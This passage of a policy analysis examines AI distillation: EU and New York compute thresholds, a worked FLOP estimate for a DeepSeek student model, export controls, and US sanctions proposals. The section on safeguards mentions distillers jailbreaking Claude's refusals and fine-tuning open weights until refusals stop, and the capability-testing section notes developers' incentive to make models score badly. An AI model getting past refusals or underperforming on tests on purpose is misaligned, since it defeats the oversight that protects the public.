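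Leaving out the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would seldom change whether a model crosses the threshold. The largest campaign Anthropic has alleged, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved 28.8 million exchanges. Even if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens and the teacher used a trillion parameters for each token, both generous assumptions, the answers would have taken about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the EU threshold. This estimate counts two operations per parameter per token. The teacher's own training would probably have taken far more compute, but the annex excludes it.

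Industry objected even to counting the compute used to generate the answers. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix and cannot isolate the compute behind the parts they keep. The final guidelines exempt public synthetic data but not private data. The objection is reasonable for a developer that has filtered and remixed its data many times, but much weaker for one that buys millions of answers from a single provider, because the invoices would show how many tokens it bought.

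Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A distilled model could qualify, but the Commission would have to find it, because providers normally have no duty to notify the Commission about models below the threshold. A distilled model slightly less capable than the best models might not qualify on capability, though the Commission could still consider its impact.

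The EU rules may also cover an undisclosed teacher model. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its provider uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher built to train a commercial student model arguably fits that description. Regulators would still have to find the teacher, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify undeclared training runs.

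These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, explicitly covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The definition covered training on a larger model's outputs, so it would have included distilling a rival's model using only its outputs.

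Three limits made the clause narrower than it looks. First, the Act's duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling Claude would have made a frontier model under the Act but had none of these duties. Second, the definition required "supervised learning", in which a student model learns from example answers. Using a rival's model to score attempts during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, would probably have fallen outside it. Third, the student had to be smaller than its teacher, which an outsider can't easily check when the teacher's size is secret.

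The clause was better suited to large American companies that distill their own models. A company that trained a teacher model with more than 10²⁶ operations, kept it private, and sold a student model that cost more than $5 million to train would have had to publish a safety protocol and record its tests before deploying the student. Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested much the same rule, without the $5 million minimum.

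Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". City & State New York (2025) called her proposal a complete rewrite and reported that the changes would largely follow California's language.

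The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the old article and replaces it with one that does not contain the word "distillation". It now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same definition. Distillation doesn't change the teacher model's weights, so the natural reading is that the teacher's compute doesn't count towards the student's total.

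Neither the bill's findings nor the quoted part of Hochul's memorandum gives a reason for dropping the clause. The simplest explanation is that New York copied California's law, which had no equivalent.

New York's amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still partly covers a teacher model that is used only internally. Large developers must manage the catastrophic risks of using frontier models internally and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, and a student model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations doesn't count as one.

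### A worked example

One example of how these rules work in practice is the 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Alibaba reported that the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the calculation below uses the smaller figure.

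The table's estimates depend on three assumptions: each of DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning samples contained 5,000 tokens, the student model trained on them twice, and R1 generated ten answers for every one DeepSeek kept. The estimates also add 5% to V3's compute to account for R1's further training, based on the ratio of that training's published cost to V3's.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
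| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on R1's samples | 6 × 32.5 billion × 8 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Generating the samples | 2 × 37 billion × 40 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| **Total without the teacher's training** | | **3.5 × 10²⁴** |
| Training R1, including V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, plus 5% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total with the teacher's training** | | **7.0 × 10²⁴** |

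The student's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or 70% if the compute used to train its teacher, R1, is included. Against the American threshold of 10²⁶, the figures are 3.5% and 7%. Including R1 doesn't bring the total over either threshold because R1 was itself well below 10²⁵. For the same reason, a rule covering students of teachers above the threshold wouldn't cover this model. Lowering the thresholds tenfold would cover it in the EU but not in the United States.

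DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the student model took less than 0.05% of the student's total compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. DeepSeek used about 1/750 of that threshold. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, and in principle the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risk. The law firm DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning quickly change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

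New York's repealed clause would not have covered the student model either, even if R1 had been a frontier model, because the fine-tuning run cost too little. It cost about $2,500 at the price per operation implied by DeepSeek's published costs for V3.

### What could replace compute

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would make more difference for students of larger models, but it would cover too many models. If R1 had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, even its smallest and narrowest student would have crossed every threshold. A minimum cost like New York's would exclude such students, but it would also exclude capable ones that are cheap to make. When the teacher belongs to a rival, its training compute is usually secret. If the teacher itself learned from another model, a regulator would have to decide how many earlier models to count.

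In principle, capability tests handle distillation best, because they measure the student model's abilities regardless of how it acquired them. The *Key concerns* submission asked the Commission to accept them as an optional alternative to compute. A law based only on such tests would need some other way to decide who must run them, since testing every fine-tuned model on the internet is impractical. Developers also have some incentive to make their models score badly, and the standard for "most advanced" changes every few months.

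Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on how a company trained its model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test, which the amended Act sets at $500 million a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill also adds a revenue test. But these tests narrow the group of companies that compute thresholds have already selected, so they don't add a wealthy company whose only strong model is distilled. A revenue test alone would miss a small laboratory that gives away a powerful model.

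Defenders of thresholds usually describe them as only a first filter, followed by closer examination. This works well for harmless models above the threshold, because in the EU their providers can present evidence and ask for an exemption. But distilled models that fall below it may never be examined closely. The Commission can partly address this by designating models below the threshold, provided it watches for capable models with low reported compute. California and New York include a 10²⁶ compute threshold in their definitions of a frontier model, so a distilled model below it does not qualify, however well it performs. New York's regulator can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028.

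## Export controls, the American lead and the spread of capabilities

US export controls rest on the expectation that fewer advanced chips will mean weaker Chinese models. Distillation lets Chinese laboratories benefit from these chips without buying them. Even with limits on chip sales, they can send questions to a model running in an American data centre and train their own models on the answers.

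### Buying answers instead of chips

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation undercuts the purpose of export controls by letting Chinese laboratories acquire abilities that the shortage of chips would otherwise have denied them. It cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the article attributes that gap partly to the difference in computing capacity. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports legislation against distillation, calls distillation a "loophole" in the chip controls.

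A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once. The Chinese team can then keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes, AsiaOne reported.

Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls but rejects the conclusion that the controls have failed. In its February post, it said observers wrongly took Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as proof that innovation can get around a chip shortage, when much of that progress depended on American models. It added that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips", so restricting chips limits distillation as well as ordinary training.

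The claim about extraction is only partly right. Collecting the answers takes almost no computing in China, because the provider's chips generate them. Training on them takes some, but little compared with pretraining. The table compares the alleged campaigns against Claude with two known fine-tuning sets and with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. It assumes 5,000 tokens per example or exchange.

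| Dataset | Examples or exchanges | Tokens | Share of V3's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's set of translated o1 answers | 10,750 | 54 million | 0.0004% |
| DeepSeek's alleged exchanges | 150,000 | 750 million | 0.005% |
| DeepSeek's samples from R1 | 800,000 | 4 billion | 0.03% |
| Moonshot's alleged exchanges | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.1% |
| MiniMax's alleged exchanges | 13 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |
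| Alleged exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators | 28.8 million | 144 billion | 1% |

One pass over even the largest of these collections would take about 1% of the compute of a run like V3's. Any laboratory with enough compute to pretrain a model has enough for that. Anthropic's point is stronger for reinforcement learning. A distiller can use Claude to write the practice problems or grade the attempts, but the student model still has to generate the attempts on the distiller's own chips.

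A company that distills therefore still needs most of the computing power it would need otherwise. It has to pretrain a base model or find one that somebody else has released, and it needs chips to serve its customers afterwards. Distillation mainly saves the research behind the teacher's skills, such as finding training tasks that work, building graders and running experiments that fail. These savings can be large, but a laboratory still needs chips to compete.

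DeepSeek's recent history supports the view that distillation cannot replace chips. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, went back to Nvidia's, and released the model well behind schedule. A Chinese technology blogger blamed limits on "computing power and cash" for V4's inability to handle anything but text. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If that is true, DeepSeek took a considerable legal risk to get hardware during the same period in which it was allegedly distilling Claude and ChatGPT. It would have had little reason to take that risk if querying those models could replace chips.

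So distillation shrinks the lead that a given chip shortage produces, but the shortage still holds the distiller back. This is a good argument for keeping the controls, but it does not establish Anthropic's further suggestion that distillation strengthens the case for them. Anthropic would need evidence that losing a chip hurts a Chinese laboratory more when it can distill from an American model than when it can't, and it offered none.

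### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with talks between the two governments told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and none gave figures. The US government was seeking support for measures against distillation, and people close to Chinese developers may prefer to credit the developers' engineering.

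The White House memorandum on distillation is more restrained than the official. It concedes that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), says they perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. If so, benchmark scores make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

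The best public measure of the gap still relies on benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. SCSP, a think tank concerned with US technological competitiveness, charts the best American and Chinese models on this index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). The values are approximate because SCSP estimated them by eye from a chart.

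| Date | American lead (index points) |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

In a later comparison in the same report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads Moonshot's Kimi K3 by five points, 163 to 158. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation, and that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from its gains from distillation.

The timing fits poorly with the view that distillation is the main cause. Nearly all of the narrowing came before February 2025, whereas the US security agencies date the industrial-scale campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened during 2025, when the campaigns were supposedly under way. This isn't conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and R1, whose training data is in dispute, brought the lead down to three points. But anyone who attributes most of the narrowing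 to distillation needs to explain why the gap narrowed in 2023 and 2024.

*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the American account badly underestimates Chinese engineering. It cites DeepSeek's designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others. These designs make it cheaper to run a model on long texts, and a distiller could not have learned them from Claude's answers, which reveal nothing about how Claude works inside. The argument is sound on efficiency, which is what a company short of chips needs most, but it is less informative about where the models learned to reason or write software.

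The Fudan article predicts that American measures against distillation will, in the short term, cause a sudden rise in the cost of the late stages of training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. Neither would follow if Chinese laboratories made little use of American models' outputs. The article also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. On this view, an American model's answers are one part of the training data, and their importance depends on what else the data includes.

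At the volumes in the table, the alleged exchanges would make up 1% of a pretraining corpus or less, so they could add little to a model's general knowledge. They would be a very large fine-tuning set, however, up to 36 times the size of the one DeepSeek used to teach its small models to reason. Distillation could therefore account for a good part of the companies' progress in reasoning, coding and tool use, the skills Anthropic says they targeted, but much less of their other progress. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The evidence supports calling distillation one factor among several, but not the main reason for the companies' progress.

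### Safeguards and open weights

American officials and companies also worry that distilled models may agree to harmful requests. Anthropic says such models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The White House goes further in its memorandum, saying that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security writes that academic and industry research suggests distillation can erode a model's safety training, but does not identify the experiments.

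Anthropic's prediction is plausible because of how distillation works. A student model learns from the examples its developer selects. If those are a million answers about code and mathematics, they contain few refusals, and the student has little chance to learn when to refuse. Distillation also doesn't copy protections that aren't in the text, such as the provider's filters that screen requests and its staff who close accounts.

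Refusals limit how far distillation can spread dangerous capabilities. When Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the distiller has no explanation to train on unless it gets past the refusal. The memorandum accuses distillers of using jailbreaking techniques to do this. General skills are harder to withhold, because a model that has learned to find and fix bugs has also learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

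Whether a distilled model refuses dangerous requests depends largely on its developer, who can add safety training after distillation or leave it out. If a Chinese model refused less often than Claude in a test, that would not prove distillation was responsible. To isolate the effect of distillation, an experimenter would have to train copies of one base model on the same questions, giving some copies a teacher model's answers and others answers from another source, and compare their refusals before any further safety training.

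Open-weight release also weakens safeguards, whether or not the model was distilled. A provider that discovers misuse of a closed model can suspend the account or add a filter. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Distillation adds to the problem by bringing open models closer in ability to the best closed ones, which leaves less time to prepare defences. Kimi K3 has alarmed Washington most, because Moonshot released it with open weights and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Fable to build it, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

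Open release also passes on whatever a model gained from distillation to companies that never queried an American model. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, argues that Chinese laboratories are already acquiring extracted abilities from one another in this way. Sanctions on the original distiller would come too late to prevent this. Just Security also raises the concern that the abilities will reach the Chinese military, citing Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but they do not show that the models' useful abilities came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

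Cheap, open models have benefits too. The Fudan article reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4-Pro, far less than the American companies charged for comparable models, and that developers had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. A hospital or factory that can run a small model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Academics in the United States also used distillation early on, training two of the first open chatbots, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

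American companies benefit as well. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, admitted in March that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Fudan scholars describe this as an American company distilling a Chinese model and cite it as proof of a double standard. It is a poor example because Anysphere fine-tuned weights that Moonshot had published for others to use. But it does show that stopping Chinese open models would hurt some American developers. Distillation's contribution to this benefit is as uncertain as its contribution to the danger.

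### The memorandum and the bill

The United States relaxed its chip controls in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and began to review applications case by case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their disclosures in February, and by April both the White House and Congress had taken up distillation.

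The White House released its memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios, on 23 April. It commits the government to share information with AI companies about distillers and their tactics, to help companies coordinate, to develop best practices with them, and to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum names no company (Defense One, 2026), but the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

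Uren compared the commitments to the ineffective measures the United States had taken against twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He criticized the memorandum for ignoring chip controls, which he considered the government's best tool. He suspected that the White House did not want a quarrel over chips before President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May.

Congress has considered stronger measures. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted the abilities of closed American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials led by the Commerce Department would then vote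 on adding each one to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The President could also choose to freeze their assets. Just Security defends leaving this choice to the President, arguing that he could then offer to withhold sanctions from a company that agrees to stop.

The assessment may be the most useful part of the bill. It would examine the role of distillation in each laboratory's work, and the government could draw on intelligence that companies lack. Its findings might settle some of the disagreement about how much distillation has helped China, if officials published enough of the evidence.

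The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law, and in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In October, Johnson reported on a separate bill in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). That bipartisan bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on countering distillation.

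Critics think the Model Theft Act defines extraction too broadly, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026). The definition relies heavily on breach of a provider's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want the definition to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company and explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. Their objection to the definition is strong, because no court is known to have enforced a ban on distillation, and the bill would let the federal government impose sanctions based partly on a private company's disputed contract term.

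Sanctions would also burden American firms. If Commerce put a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, cloud providers and platforms that host models would have to check whether their customers were connected to it. Asset freezes would go further and affect payments, hosting and licences. Just Security acknowledges that they would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends exemptions and time to wind down existing arrangements.

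The Entity List may not achieve much. Companies on it have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, and Chinese laboratories have rented computing abroad or carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the September advisory accused it of distilling American models. Z.AI has remained in business, though some of the alleged distillation may predate the listing.

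### Sharing information between rivals

Better detection would avoid many of these problems, but each provider sees only its own traffic. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who compared finding distillers among ordinary customers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A reseller that spreads its requests over several providers is even harder to spot. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

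OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg reported in April that they were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allows. Competitors who discuss which customers to turn away can appear to be organising a boycott. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and attack methods would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers are likely to hold them back until the government gives clearer guidance.

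In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress protected such sharing by law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the Just Security article's author, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. Such a statement would require few resources and punish nobody. It would need some limits, however, because the companies sharing information also have a commercial interest in keeping out new competitors.

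### Beijing's response and the November chip rule

China's Foreign Ministry called the April accusations groundless and said they smeared the achievements of the country's AI industry. Its embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice at the July talks in Chengdu. Commerce Department officials made a narrower complaint there, warning that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft.

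The Fudan scholars accuse the United States of turning a technical question into a security one to protect its companies' investments. They are right that American companies have a large financial interest in the outcome. Although they discuss Anthropic's announcement at length, however, they say little about the fraudulent accounts, which distinguish the alleged campaigns from the ordinary practice that Chinese officials defend.

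By November the United States had returned to tightening chip controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and have 90 days to obtain them for pending deals (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

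The rule should make it harder for Chinese laboratories to pretrain models abroad, and pretraining accounts for most of a distiller's computing costs. But the rule targets access to chips, and a laboratory that buys Claude's answers through a reseller doesn't rent the chips that produce them, so providers still have to detect these purchases themselves.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Commerce issued the rule. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and there was no sign of an agreement on distillation. The same article says the US government is considering a rule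 that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The rule would affect Anysphere and other companies that build on Chinese weights, whether or not distillation was used to train those models.
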